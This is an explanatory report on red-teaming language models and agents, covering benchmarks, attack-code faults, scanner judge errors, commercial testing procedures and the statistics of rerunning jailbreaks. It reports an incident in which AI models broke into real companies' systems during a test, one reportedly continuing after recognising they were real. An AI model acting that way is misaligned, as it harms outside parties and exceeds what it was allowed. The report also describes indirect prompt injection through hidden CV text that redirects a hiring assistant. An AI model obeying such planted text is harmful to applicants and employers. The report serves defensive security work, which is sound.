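HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, each supply a list of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, with roughly 500 in HarmBench and 100 in JailbreakBench. HarmBench includes a model trained to judge the replies. JailbreakBench also specifies a judge and keeps an archive of successful attack prompts.

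An archive like this allows two checks. Resending an old prompt to a new version of a model shows whether the developer has fixed that vulnerability. Rerunning the attack method to search for new prompts shows whether the model has become harder to attack. A model could easily pass the first check and fail the second, particularly if its developer trained it on the archive.

AgentDojo sets its goals in advance inside simulated workplaces, and a program judges each attack by inspecting the simulation after the agent has finished. If the attack was supposed to make the agent send a certain email, the program checks whether the email was sent. This avoids most of the difficulty of judging free text, but it works only when a successful attack leaves a trace that a program can check.

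In early 2024, HarmBench tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences and found no method that succeeded against every model and no model that resisted every method. In AgentDojo's original tests, attacks hijacked the best agents in fewer than a quarter of cases. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies. CAISI later succeeded with attacks written for one model, which suggests that the low early rates partly reflected weak attacks.

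### Faults in the research code

Shared goals and judges don't help much if the attack code is faulty. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which introduces a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, documents several such faults in earlier research code. The toolbox contains 12 attack algorithms, and its companion package, JudgeZoo, contains 13 judges from earlier work. JudgeZoo warns users when their settings differ from those of the original study.

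The most consequential fault involves sequences of tokens that no typed text can produce. An attack called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses a model's internal parameters to search for a string of tokens that, when added to a request, makes the model comply. The search works directly on tokens, so it can settle on a sequence that a real attacker, who can only type text, couldn't enter. For example, it might choose a token for "un" followed by one for "fair", when the model's software always turns the typed word "unfair" into a single token.

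Earlier code tried to catch sequences that are impossible to type by converting the added string into text and back and checking that it was unchanged. It checked the string by itself, so it missed cases where the string's first characters merge with the end of the request. *AdversariaLLM* checks the entire conversation. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, this caught 2% more impossible sequences than existing filters, and the difference affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that passed the older filters were impossible to type.

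This fault makes an attack look stronger than it is, since some of its successes could never occur in practice. Other token errors, such as misplaced spaces and wrong end-of-turn markers, can make an attack look weaker. When the Munich team corrected the token handling but kept the same model weights, goals and attack algorithm, attack success rose by up to 28% on some models. A model that resisted attacks under the old code might have done so partly because of these errors.

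Two other faults affect reruns more directly. To save time, researchers usually have a model process many prompts together. This can change the replies even when the model always picks the most likely next token, though it shouldn't. With Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the standard code gave the same reply as when the prompt was processed alone only 19% of the time over 256 tokens. The toolbox's replacement raised this to 71%.

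Some models' input templates insert the current date, so a tester who reruns the same file a month later sends a slightly different input without knowing it. *AdversariaLLM* stores the complete sequence of tokens for every step, so a later reader can at least see the difference.

The toolbox also measures effort by the number of queries, elapsed time and computation. It separates the effort of finding a prompt from that of sampling replies, because attacks differ a lot in how they divide effort between the two. Most of GCG's effort goes into finding a good prompt. Another attack, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request and sends huge numbers of versions.

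The people who built the replacement made these measurements, but anyone can check them because the code is public. The toolbox is more limited outside research because it works mainly on open-weight models and doesn't directly support defences added around a model. Results can also still vary slightly between computers. The CV assistant's owner could use it to learn something about the underlying model, but not whether the assistant's filters work.

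### How often the scanners misjudge

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research tested how far users can trust open scanners' verdicts. In the second half of 2024 they compared garak, PyRIT, Giskard, from the company of the same name, and Meta's CyberSecEval, which focuses on insecure and malicious code. They sent about 5,000 prompts from the four tools to four models: Llama 3 8B, Command R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. Each tool's own judge scored the replies. The researchers then labelled more than a thousand replies by hand and calculated a margin of error for each judge.

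The table gives a selection of the results, with the lowest and highest figures across the four models.

| Tool and type of attack | Prompts | Success rate by the tool's own judge | Printed margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreaks | 802 | 39–73% | 10.7–17.2% |
| garak, biased or offensive continuations | 2,852 | 11–25% | 13.2–26.4% |
| PyRIT, jailbreaks | 310 | 7–30% | 0.01–15.8% |
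| PyRIT, multi-turn | 20 | 9–45% | 0.1–22.7% |
| Giskard, jailbreaks | 90 | 8–57% | 3.1–12.6% |
| CyberSecEval, code generation | 757 | 10–20% | 18.1–19.8% |

The worst case was garak's continuation prompts on Command R, where the margin of error was 26%. Brokman and colleagues equate this with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. The margin was larger than the 23% success rate garak had reported. The margin also exceeded the success rate in CyberSecEval's code tests on all four models.

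The errors had simple causes. One rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, but the word appeared in a reply offering to produce unethical content. Another rule required a colon after a persona's name, so it missed a successful attack in which the model's reply left the colon out. A language model acting as judge identified the harmful part of a reply that first refused and then complied, but still rated the reply safe because it contained a refusal. Giskard's software added a baseless requirement that the target include a reporting mechanism for its users, then marked a good refusal as a failure for not including one.

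Brokman and colleagues conclude that the language-model judges of PyRIT and Giskard were the most reliable. This may be right, but some of the printed error margins are hard to believe. With 20 prompts, a single wrong verdict is a 5% error, yet the margins for PyRIT's multi-turn attacks include 0.1% and 0.2%. Some figures are probably fractions with a stray percent sign, so that 0.1% should be 10%. If so, PyRIT's multi-turn judge was wrong about as often as garak's judge was on jailbreaks, and PyRIT's lead in reliability is smaller than reported.

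The paper's claim that garak's attacks were of the highest quality is even weaker. On Command R, garak reported success for 73% of its jailbreak prompts and PyRIT for 8%, but the two tools used different prompts and different judges. To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the judges, one judge could score every reply, with people checking a sample from each tool.

All these percentages describe 2024 software, including garak 0.9.0.14, and both the tools and the models have changed a great deal since. The same kinds of error are likely to persist even if the rates change, because a word list still can't account for context.

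The study also recommended that regulators set a minimum accuracy for scanners' judges. garak's maintainers have since taken a step toward this by testing detectors against replies with known labels and grading them from "critical" to "excellent". But according to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, people wrote only some of those labels, language models wrote the rest, and some detectors have no grade. When a detector has no measured error rates, garak calculates its confidence intervals as if the detector were perfect, so an interval can be narrow even when the estimate is badly wrong.

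### What the tools leave to the tester

Users of these tools still have to choose a threat model themselves. *garak*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, notes that a security weakness in one context may not be an issue in another. For example, GPT-2 failed part of the profanity test, and garak prints the same "FAIL" whether the model is meant for a novelist, who might not mind a writing assistant that swears, or for a school, which would mind a great deal.

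Some tools use information about the target's context. Giskard used a written description of the target to tailor its attacks and to generate requirements for the replies, and Promptfoo takes the target's purpose as input. This helps, but the tester still has to know what to include. For example, a company's recruiters might know that nobody rereads the CVs that the assistant rejects, so a hidden instruction to reject a rival applicant would do more damage than one to approve a friend. A scanner won't have this information unless someone provides it.

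The tools also don't confirm findings, although their output can look confirmed. DefectDojo, a program for tracking security problems, can import garak's hit log. According to DefectDojo's *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)*, the program merges all hits with the same probe, target and detector into one "Finding" and calculates a severity from the detector's score and the probe's family. No person has checked the resulting dashboard entry, and its severity doesn't depend on whether the target can send emails or only chat. The documentation for Strands Agents, another open framework, tells users to print the full conversation to verify a verdict by eye.

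Whether running a scanner counts as red teaming depends on how red teaming is defined. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a tutorial for developers from the software company Red Hat, presents a garak scan as a reader's first red-teaming exercise. NVIDIA itself, summarising a study of how practitioners work, describes red teaming as manual, done in teams and aimed at exploration and novelty rather than repeatability. Under that definition, garak complements red teaming, and NVIDIA relies on human red teams as a critical part of its decisions to release models.

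NVIDIA's description fits the evidence on judges better, because a person has to read at least some of the replies before the numbers are of much use. But the tutorial is right that a scan is a cheap way to start. A team with an untested internal chatbot can run one the same afternoon, and an attacker with the same free program could have found whatever the scan finds.

NVIDIA's *garak* reports that many companies have built products on the tool. One scanner, from the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, offers 179 of garak's community probes along with scheduled scans and trend tracking. A customer who pays for testing may therefore be getting prompts that anyone can download. If so, the fee must be for choosing the tests, adapting them to the business and reading the replies.

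## What does a client get from a commercial red team?

Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) reports that many buyers can't tell whether a vendor can test how a real AI system behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. Anyone can download such a set for free, so before signing, a buyer needs to know what else the vendor will do.

Commercial red teams sell expert consultants' time, access to an automated platform, or work by a crowd of recruited testers, and some sell a mixture. What a client gets depends partly on which of these it buys.

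### Consultants, platforms and recruited testers

In a consulting project, a few specialists study the client's system, attack it for an agreed number of days and write a report. They can follow up a strange reply, combine two small weaknesses into a serious one, and explain the results to the client's engineers. But their time is expensive, and their findings cover only the version they tested, not one the client releases a month later.

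A platform is software that the client can run again whenever the system changes. CrowdStrike (2026), a large security company, described one made by the start-up Dreadnode when it announced that it would buy the firm. The user states in plain language what to test, and the platform runs more than 100 known attack strategies, ranks the findings by severity, maps them to ATLAS and OWASP's lists, and produces a report for whoever decides on the release. Zscaler (2025), a cloud-security company, advertises more than 5,000 attack simulations in the platform it acquired with another start-up, SPLX.

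Neither company explains how it counts, so these numbers don't show that the second platform is fifty times as thorough. A "strategy" sounds like a technique, which can yield thousands of prompts, while a "simulation" might be a single scenario. Both numbers come from press releases that give no figures for how many real weaknesses the platform finds or misses, which a buyer would most like to know.

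Recruited testers cost little per attempt. The prize fund of Gray Swan's competition, which had 464 participants, works out at about 15 cents per attack attempt, or $86 per participant, excluding the cost of running the event. A bug-bounty programme is similar but pays outsiders for each finding it accepts. A crowd probably tries more varied ideas than three consultants would, but someone still has to judge the submissions. Gray Swan's participants submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts. A company with a confidential system will also hesitate to give hundreds of strangers access to it, so competitions suit models that the public can already use.

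### An engagement from permission to retest

Consulting is the hardest of the three to picture from outside because confidentiality agreements cover the work, but some firms publish their procedures. Ajayi's *AI Red Teaming Methodology*, in a version from October 2026, describes the procedure that Hacken, a security-auditing firm, says it uses. The document can't show how closely any one project follows that procedure, but a client can compare a proposal with it line by line.

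Suppose the employer with the CV assistant hires such a firm. They first agree on scope and permission, since attacking a computer system without its owner's consent can be a crime. They sign rules of engagement, which list the systems under test, the test accounts, the data testers may use, the limits on cost and speed, the emergency contacts, the conditions for stopping, and how to clean up afterwards. Hacken requires explicit written authorisation for third-party services and for riskier work, such as testing the live system, involving real users, tricking employees or using tools destructively. If the employer rents its model from a developer, it can permit attacks on its own assistant but not on the developer's servers.

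The firm then builds a threat model by asking what the client wants to protect and which outcomes would be unacceptable. The employer might list three: an unqualified candidate gets an interview, one applicant's details turn up in another's rejection letter, and the assistant emails the whole applicant list to a stranger. The firm turns these into scenarios that it will try to bring about.

This choice limits what the red team can find. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives the example of a bank that hires people to test its security. They need lockpicks to test the building, but lockpicks would look suspicious on someone trying to talk his way past the staff. If the testers' tools don't match the bank's priorities, the bank may get a false sense of security. Likewise, a team that can only send chat messages won't discover what the assistant does with hidden text in a CV.

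The client decides how much access to give. In a black-box test, the firm sees only what a user sees. In a grey-box test, it also gets some design documents, logs, test identities and limited source code. In a white-box test, it can read the source code, system prompt, policies and tool settings. Hacken needs, among other things, diagrams of the data flows, the versions of the model and its filters, the permissions of each tool, a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing), and a list of actions that should always require human approval.

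A white-box tester can look up whether the assistant needs a recruiter's approval before it sends an invitation, which a black-box tester might spend a day working out. Black-box testing matches the access real applicants have, but a determined attacker can take months, while the firm has perhaps two weeks. Extra access makes up for some of the missing time. The firm's report should state which kind of access the testers had, because finding nothing in two weeks is much weaker evidence if they had only black-box access.

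During testing, the team first records the configuration so that it can repeat its results. It then looks for weaknesses specific to AI, such as injection through documents or poisoning of an agent's memory, along with ordinary flaws in logins, interfaces and cloud settings. The team can do much of this with free software. Hacken's list of suitable tools includes garak, PyRIT, Giskard and AgentDojo. Hacken also warns its auditors not to send client data to an outside service unless the contract allows it.

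When an attack seems to work, the team reproduces it safely, using synthetic data, tools that do nothing harmful when the agent calls them, and canary secrets, which are fake passwords planted to see whether they leak. Hacken tells its auditors not to infer a compromise from the model's text alone. If the assistant writes that it has emailed the applicant list, the tester checks whether an email went out, because a language model can generate text describing an action it never took. The team repeats important cases and compares the results with those from harmless inputs.

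Hacken treats each automated scanner result as a "candidate" until a person has confirmed that an attacker could reach the weakness, that it has the stated impact and that it can be reproduced. This is stricter than DefectDojo's import, which turns scanner results into "Findings" before anyone has reviewed them. Hacken keeps a record of rejected candidates, with the reason for each rejection and the conditions for trying again.

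Each confirmed finding goes into the report as an entry with eleven fields. Some, such as the title, severity and recommendation, would appear in any security report. Because AI systems can behave differently from run to run, the entry also gives the number of runs, the success rate, the results on harmless inputs, and the version of every component. It separates the impact that the testers observed from what they think could follow. For the CV assistant, the observed impact might be three wrong recommendations, while the possible impact could be a whole hiring round distorted by applicants who have heard about the trick.

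Hacken rates findings on a scale from critical to informational. It counts a jailbreak as a security vulnerability only if the jailbreak crosses a boundary that Hacken and the client agreed on or leads to concrete harm. An obscene poem from the CV assistant would probably count only as an observation. That is sensible for an internal tool, but the poem would be the main worry for a children's chatbot, so the chatbot's owner has to write a ban on obscene output into the requirements before testing starts.

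After the client repairs what it can, the firm can test again. Hacken marks a problem as resolved only after independently checking the repair against the original attack, variants designed to get round the repair, and cases that worked before. It tests variants because a developer can block one sentence without removing the weakness. Retesting the cases that worked before would catch an assistant that now rejects every CV. Hacken describes this verification audit as optional, and a client that doesn't order it has to rely on its own engineers to confirm that the repair works.

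| Phase | What Hacken lists as deliverables |
|---|---|
| Planning | Rules of engagement, map of the system and its trust boundaries, test plan with repetitions and success criteria, threat scenarios, data-handling plan |
| Testing | Interim updates, accounts of what an attacker could achieve, table of affected assets and users, success rates with baselines |
| Follow-up | Final report, repair plan with owners and deadlines, verification report |

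### What the client sees and the public doesn't

A client of a commercial red-teaming firm can learn far more about a test than an outsider can from most published research. The table applies the six layers of openness to Hacken's document.

| Layer | Promised to the client | Open to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Technique description | Scenarios written for this system | General categories of attack |
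| Code | Proof-of-concept material for each finding | Names of tools that auditors may use |
| Attack prompts | The test set, and cleaned-up prompts in the findings | None |
| Judge | Success criteria agreed in advance | Severity scale and general rules |
| Target's version and settings | Recorded in each finding | None |
| Raw transcripts | Cleaned-up extracts as evidence | None |

The last row has a gap even for the client. Hacken's auditors collect transcripts during the test, but the list of deliverables doesn't include a full set of transcripts covering the failed attempts. A client that wants to count the successes again later should ask for the full set in the contract.

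Buyers of a platform may see less of the method, since the vendor can keep its attack library and its judge's instructions private. The public rarely sees the results of either product unless the firm or its client releases them, as Scale AI and Dreadnode have done with selected work.

### What the fee pays for

The most obvious thing a client gets is labour. If the firm runs 200 attempts against the CV assistant and a tester spends three minutes on each reply, reading them takes ten hours. Free scanners do not remove this work, because people still have to check the results.

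The value of expertise is harder to estimate. CAISI's AgentDojo experiment gives an idea of what specialists can add to a standard test, but those specialists worked for two governments, so it doesn't show that the average vendor is as good.

Testers also have to learn how the client's business works. A consultant can ask the recruiters what happens to the CVs that the assistant rejects. An in-house team like Microsoft's, which has tested 100 products, starts with much of this knowledge. An outside firm has to acquire it at the client's expense, and a platform has only the information that its user enters.

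The contract makes the firm responsible for staying within the agreed scope, protecting the data it sees and doing the work it has promised. The licences of garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo, by contrast, disclaim all warranties, so a company that relies on these tools has nobody to hold responsible if the results are wrong.

Hacken does not guarantee that it will find every vulnerability, and it points out that repeated runs can't prove that a system never misbehaves. Its results apply to the versions it tested on the dates it tested them. If a developer changes a hosted model, the report becomes partly out of date, even if the client has changed nothing. Hacken also states that its assessment is neither a legal opinion nor a certification, so a company that shows customers the report as proof that its assistant is safe or lawful is claiming more than the testers did.

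### How OWASP tells strong vendors from weak ones

A client with no expertise of its own can't easily judge a provider's. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, from February 2026, is a guide for buyers in this position. It covers both service firms and red-teaming tools, and treats simple systems (such as chatbots) separately from advanced ones (such as agents that use tools).

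Help Net Security summarises the signs that the guide tells buyers to look for. Strong vendors:

- run tests over many turns of conversation and can reproduce them
- write tests for the client's system and find things that nobody had found before
- have people verify the serious findings
- can test systems that keep information between sessions
- explain what a technical failure would mean for the business.

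Weak vendors pass off stock jailbreak collections as their own work, promise complete coverage or one-click testing, or check what a model writes but not which tools it calls. An employer could quickly check for the last fault by seeing whether a vendor asks what the CV assistant can do with the mailbox, since that is the most dangerous part.

Commercial red teams can still use free tools, and Hacken does so openly. OWASP objects to vendors who present other people's prompts as original research. A buyer can address this by asking which attacks the vendor wrote for the contract.

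OWASP also wants vendors to report measurements that relate to a real risk. For chatbots, these include how often jailbreaks succeed, how often attacks get past the filters, how often the chatbot hallucinates and how severe leaks are. For systems that look up company documents before answering, vendors should measure how reliable the lookup remains under attack. When testing agents, vendors should measure how often they make unsafe tool calls and, in systems with several agents, how often a compromised agent contaminates another.

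The guide warns against scores when the vendor won't explain how it calculates severity or how a buyer could reproduce the result. In a hypothetical example, a platform scores targets by the percentage of tests they pass, and a chatbot that passes 87 of 100 tests gets 87. The vendor then adds 100 easy tests, and the chatbot passes them all. Its score rises to 93.5 although the chatbot hasn't changed. A client that sees only the score will think the chatbot has become more secure.

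Good logs are the best protection against this. OWASP expects a vendor's logs to allow deterministic replay of multi-step attacks, so that someone can resend exactly the same sequence. The target may still answer differently, so the log should also contain the original replies. *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), a review of the guide by the German security-testing firm usd, also lists clear logs of attack attempts and success rates among the guide's main criteria.

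The same logs can endanger the client, because they contain its system prompt, its documents and the exact wording of attacks that work. Buyers should therefore ask how long the vendor keeps the data, who can read it, how it separates sensitive prompts and outputs from other material, and whether it passes anything to the companies whose models it uses. For example, if a platform uses another company's language model as its judge, that company may receive every reply from the CV assistant, including applicants' details. For sensitive systems, OWASP suggests tools the client can run on its own machines.

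usd calls the guide solid but criticises three things about it. One is the division into simple and advanced systems, since a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. This seems right. By the guide's own examples, an assistant for a personnel department counts as simple, yet the CV assistant could send out interview invitations. A buyer should sort systems by what they can do and not by what they look like.

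usd's other objections are that the guide gives automated tools too much prominence and that it neglects the websites, apps and databases around the model. The firm sells manual tests of whole systems, so it would benefit if buyers agreed. The point about automation nevertheless fits what Brokman and colleagues found about automatic judges, and Hacken also tests the surrounding software. usd adds that German-speaking buyers would call most of these services penetration tests. A buyer who compares offers from several countries should therefore go by the list of deliverables, as the names tell them little.

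### Containment as part of the service

A firm that tests an agent also has to keep it from doing damage outside the test. In 2026 this containment failed at Irregular, which measures for AI developers how well their models can carry out cyberattacks. Unlike in the tests described so far, the model is the attacker in Irregular's tests, but any agent with tools and a network connection raises the same problem.

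In May, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three outside companies during a test that should have involved only fictional ones. *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* (The Business Times) reports that one of the fictional companies happened to have the same name as a real one. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Meta model got into another company's service. Irregular has confirmed that these breaches, and others by OpenAI and Anthropic models, were part of the same issue. OpenAI says a misunderstanding with Irregular left the test systems connected to the live internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation.

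Constantin attributes this mainly to poor supplier management, and much less to four laboratories losing control of four models. That seems right, but the models may not have behaved equally well. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Gemini stopped by itself in each case, while Anthropic's Claude carried on after recognising that the companies were real. A client can't count on its model to notice that the test environment is faulty.

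The contract should therefore cover containment as well as the report. OWASP's criteria already include safe sandboxes for destructive tool calls, and Hacken asks clients about limits on outgoing connections and agrees with them on conditions for stopping. But OpenAI and Irregular apparently misunderstood each other about the setup, which a contract clause alone would not have prevented. Before the agent starts, someone has to try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. For the CV assistant, this would mean sending an email from the test mailbox and making sure that it doesn't arrive.

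In mid-September Irregular said that it had fixed all known issues on its side weeks earlier. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* quotes Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, as saying that the company worked with its partner on changes to the testing process. Both assurances come from the parties involved, so a future client could reasonably ask to see the new procedure or have a third party check it.

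### The client pays, and often decides what gets published

The way these incidents became public also shows a weakness of paid testing. Irregular told the developers in late July. The four companies then disclosed their cases separately over seven weeks, and Google confirmed its case only after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. ETV Bharat reported that Google saw no need to announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked as intended.

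Each of the four companies could have seen the incident as an isolated mishap. Only Irregular could see the pattern from the start, and it didn't publicly confirm the connection until September. The delay doesn't prove that its contracts forbade it to speak earlier. But a tester often knows the results for several clients, and if each client controls the publication of its own results, a fault they share can stay hidden longer than it would in an open project's bug list.

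Payment can also influence a test before there are results to publish. The client chooses the firm, sets the scope and decides whether to hire it again. A client that wants a clean report can leave the riskiest component out of scope, and the testers can then truthfully write that they found nothing serious in what they examined. A firm that hopes for more work may also feel some pressure to be lenient.

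Commercial red teams are also tempted to inflate the number of vulnerabilities, because a report with few findings makes the fee look wasted. Hacken's informational category is meant to counter this by keeping untested suspicions and advice on quality out of the vulnerability count.

In Hacken's scheme, "Risk accepted" means that the client has decided to leave a problem unfixed. This can be a good decision, but a summary that reports "no open findings" might include several accepted risks. A customer or regulator who receives one should ask for the scope, the number of accepted risks and the reasons for accepting them.

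### The new owners of the testing tools

Three buyers announced purchases of AI testing companies within a year, and only one announcement included a promise about open code.

| Buyer | Company | Announced | Status at the announcement | Promise about open code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zscaler | SPLX | 3 November 2025 | Acquired | None |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | 9 March 2026 | Agreed, subject to closing conditions | To continue building the open-source project |
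| CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | 3 November 2026 | Agreed, subject to closing conditions | None |

SPLX (2025) and Zscaler confirmed the sale of SPLX on the same day. CrowdStrike has signed an agreement to buy Dreadnode but has not completed the purchase. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* gives a reported price of about $95 million for Dreadnode, with the deal expected to close by the end of January 2027.

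Promptfoo is the most important case for users of open methods, because so many people use its free program. OpenAI (2026) plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses to build and run AI agents, and to continue the open-source project. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, go further in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, saying they will maintain the open suite for any AI model or application and keep supporting many providers. They also report that over 350,000 developers have used Promptfoo and that 130,000 use it each month. These are the company's own figures, and they measure popularity, not how well the program finds weaknesses.

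The promises include no dates or minimum level of effort, and they don't rule out keeping the best new features exclusive to Frontier. Promptfoo had 23 employees when it announced the sale. If OpenAI assigned most of them to Frontier, the open program could slowly fall behind without anyone breaking a promise. Its MIT licence gives users some protection, since anyone may copy the existing code and develop it further, but they would have to find people to write new attacks.

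OpenAI also has an interest in how its own models compare with its competitors' in such tests, though nothing in the announcements suggests that it will tamper with the tests. Users can read the open program's code to see whether it treats OpenAI's models differently, but they can't do this with the parts that run only inside Frontier. The purchase is therefore a bigger problem for a company that builds and tests its agents on Frontier and has no second tool to check the results.

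Zscaler and CrowdStrike raise a different concern because they sell defences as well as tests. Zscaler combines SPLX's red teaming with guardrails that block attacks while a system is running. CrowdStrike plans to turn Dreadnode's findings into recommended settings for Falcon Guardian, its own protection product. Getting the finding and the fix together can save a client weeks. But the seller also has a reason to look hardest for problems that its own product solves, and less reason to look for those with a different remedy, such as removing the CV assistant's access to the mailbox.

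CrowdStrike plans to use Dreadnode's testing data to improve its own SafeMind models. Its announcement doesn't specify whether this includes customers' prompts and replies, so a buyer should ask. According to CrowdStrike, the Dreadnode platform also lets operators reclassify findings and change their severity, after which the dashboard recalculates its figures. Human correction is necessary because automatic judges are often wrong, and the operators record their reasons. But an operator may work for the company being tested, so anyone who relies on an exported report should ask for the original grades and the recorded reasons as well as the final grades.

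## How far can an outsider reproduce or audit a published finding?

A client can require full transcripts in its contract, but outsiders, such as other researchers, journalists or the client's customers, have only what the tester published. If they repeat a published attack and it fails, the original finding may still have been correct.

### Why a rerun can give a different result

A jailbreak that worked once can fail on a rerun by chance, because a language model usually picks each token at random from several likely ones. A tester can set the software to take the most likely token every time, but the Munich team found with its toolbox that replies can still change when a model processes many prompts together.

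The model may also have changed. Developers often sell access under a general name that later points to a newer version. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked what 13 developers disclose about their flagship models. All 13 published a change log, but six (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) disclosed no protocol for naming and retiring versions. An outsider may therefore struggle to tell whether the version tested in an old report is still the one in use. This matters less for DeepSeek and Meta, because anyone can download their models and keep a copy.

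Hidden instructions can make the same model behave differently depending on how it is accessed. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. Someone who finds a jailbreak in one may be unable to repeat it in the other. Filters around the model have the same effect, and an outsider often can't tell whether the filter or the model refused.

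Testing a model can itself change how the model behaves. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, so that it can refuse more when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. An outsider who sends hundreds of jailbreaks from one account might well trigger such a flag, and would from then on be testing a model that refuses more than it does for unflagged users.

An agent's test results also depend on which tools it can use. Suppose a tester reports that an instruction planted in a CV made a hiring assistant email the applicant list to a stranger, and the employer then removes the assistant's access to email. The attack will fail when rerun, even if the model follows the planted instruction as readily as before. The employer has prevented the harm, but the weakness will matter again if the assistant regains access.

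The judge may have changed too. Maintainers extend their word lists, and a judge that is a hosted language model can change without notice, just as the target can. The success rate can then rise or fall even if the target gives the same replies. An outsider who has the old replies can check for this by running the new judge on them. If its verdicts differ from the published ones, the judge accounts for at least some of the change.

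### Replaying, resending and regenerating

An outsider can replay a stored transcript by reviewing the recorded conversation, perhaps with a better judge, without contacting the target. (OWASP uses "deterministic replay" to mean sending the same messages again.) A replay shows whether the original verdict was right. For example, if the mail server's log shows that the applicant list went out, nobody has to make the assistant send it again. But a replay can't show that the weakness still exists, and the outsider has to trust that the transcript is genuine and that the tester kept the transcripts of failed attempts.

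An outsider who resends the published prompts is testing the current version of the system. If the attack succeeds, those exact prompts still work. A failure is harder to interpret, because the developer may have fixed the weakness, blocked only that wording, or changed nothing, in which case the attempt failed due to different settings or chance.

To regenerate an attack, an outsider uses the original technique to produce new prompts. If these work, the weakness extends beyond one wording, and the developer can't claim to have fixed it by blocking the old prompts. If they fail, the new prompts may be worse than the originals. The outsider can check for this by first trying them on an open-weight model that the attack worked on in the original study. If they fail there too, the problem is probably in the attack.

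*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes more than 450 transformations that Dreadnode applies to prompts. Some of these, such as Base64 encoding, give the same result on every run, but translating a prompt or rewriting it for a persona requires a language model, whose wording will vary.

Resending and regenerating both require permission. RockCyber's *AI Red Team Evaluation Methods* (2026), a guide from a security consultancy, cites research showing that leading developers' terms of service prohibit independent testing for the most sensitive flaws. Some researchers who tested in good faith had their accounts suspended without warning, a risk that someone who only replays a transcript doesn't run.

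### How many attempts a rerun needs

Suppose an attack works with probability p each time someone sends it, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 5%, twenty attempts all fail with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. More than a third of the people who honestly rerun this genuine finding twenty times will see nothing. For a 95% chance of at least one success, 0.95^K has to fall to 5% or less, which takes 59 attempts. (After 58, the chance that all have failed is still 5.1%.)

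The same reasoning limits what anyone can conclude from a series of failures. If the true success rate is p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5%, since at any higher rate such a run of failures would be even less likely. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

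Twenty failed attempts leave an upper bound of about 15% (13.9% without the approximation), so they are compatible with a success rate of 5%. A developer who wants to show that a fix has reduced the rate below 1% needs about 300 failures in a row. The approximation is useless for very small samples, since with three failed attempts it gives a bound of 100%, while the exact bound is 63%.

These formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is reasonable for one prompt sent repeatedly in fresh conversations but poor for an average over many different attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong injection in a Gray Swan test succeeded against that 2025 model 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent and each had a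 4.7% chance of success, the formula would predict 38% and 99%.

Repeated attempts can succeed less often than the average success rate suggests, probably because some attacks or scenarios work often and others hardly ever. In an extreme case, 5% of the prompts in a collection always work and the rest never do. The average success rate is 5%, but someone who picks one prompt at random and sends it twenty times still has only a 5% chance of success, not the 64% expected if each attempt had an independent 5% chance. An outsider therefore needs the success rate of each prompt as well as the average.

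Publishing only the prompts that worked can also mislead an outsider who tries to reproduce them. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 different prompts once each, and each has a 5% chance of working. About 50 will work, and the tester publishes these as successful jailbreaks. When an outsider sends each of the 50 once, only two or three work, even though the system hasn't changed. The outsider may wrongly conclude that the developer has blocked the rest. The tester could have avoided this by resending every successful prompt several times before publishing it.

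As models get better at resisting attacks, reproducing a successful attack without the original inputs takes more attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan test, the success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If every attempt were equally likely to work, each would have about a 0.13% chance of success, and an outsider would need roughly 2,200 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. The exact inputs that worked are therefore the most useful thing a tester can share.

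### A record that someone else can use

RockCyber says a record of a finding needs at least five things: the exact input, the version and configuration of the system, the full output, the conditions of access, and the kind of harm. The list is a good start, but it leaves out the number of attempts and the judge. Without the number of attempts, an outsider doesn't know whether to send the input once or 150 times.

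Here is a fuller record for the CV assistant, with invented data:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Hidden text in a CV can make the assistant recommend an unqualified candidate |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection, AML.T0051.001 in ATLAS release 2026.07 |
| Target | Exact model version and assistant build; system prompt, tool permissions, filters and sampling settings attached |
| Access | Ordinary applicant account on a staging copy, 14 to 16 September |
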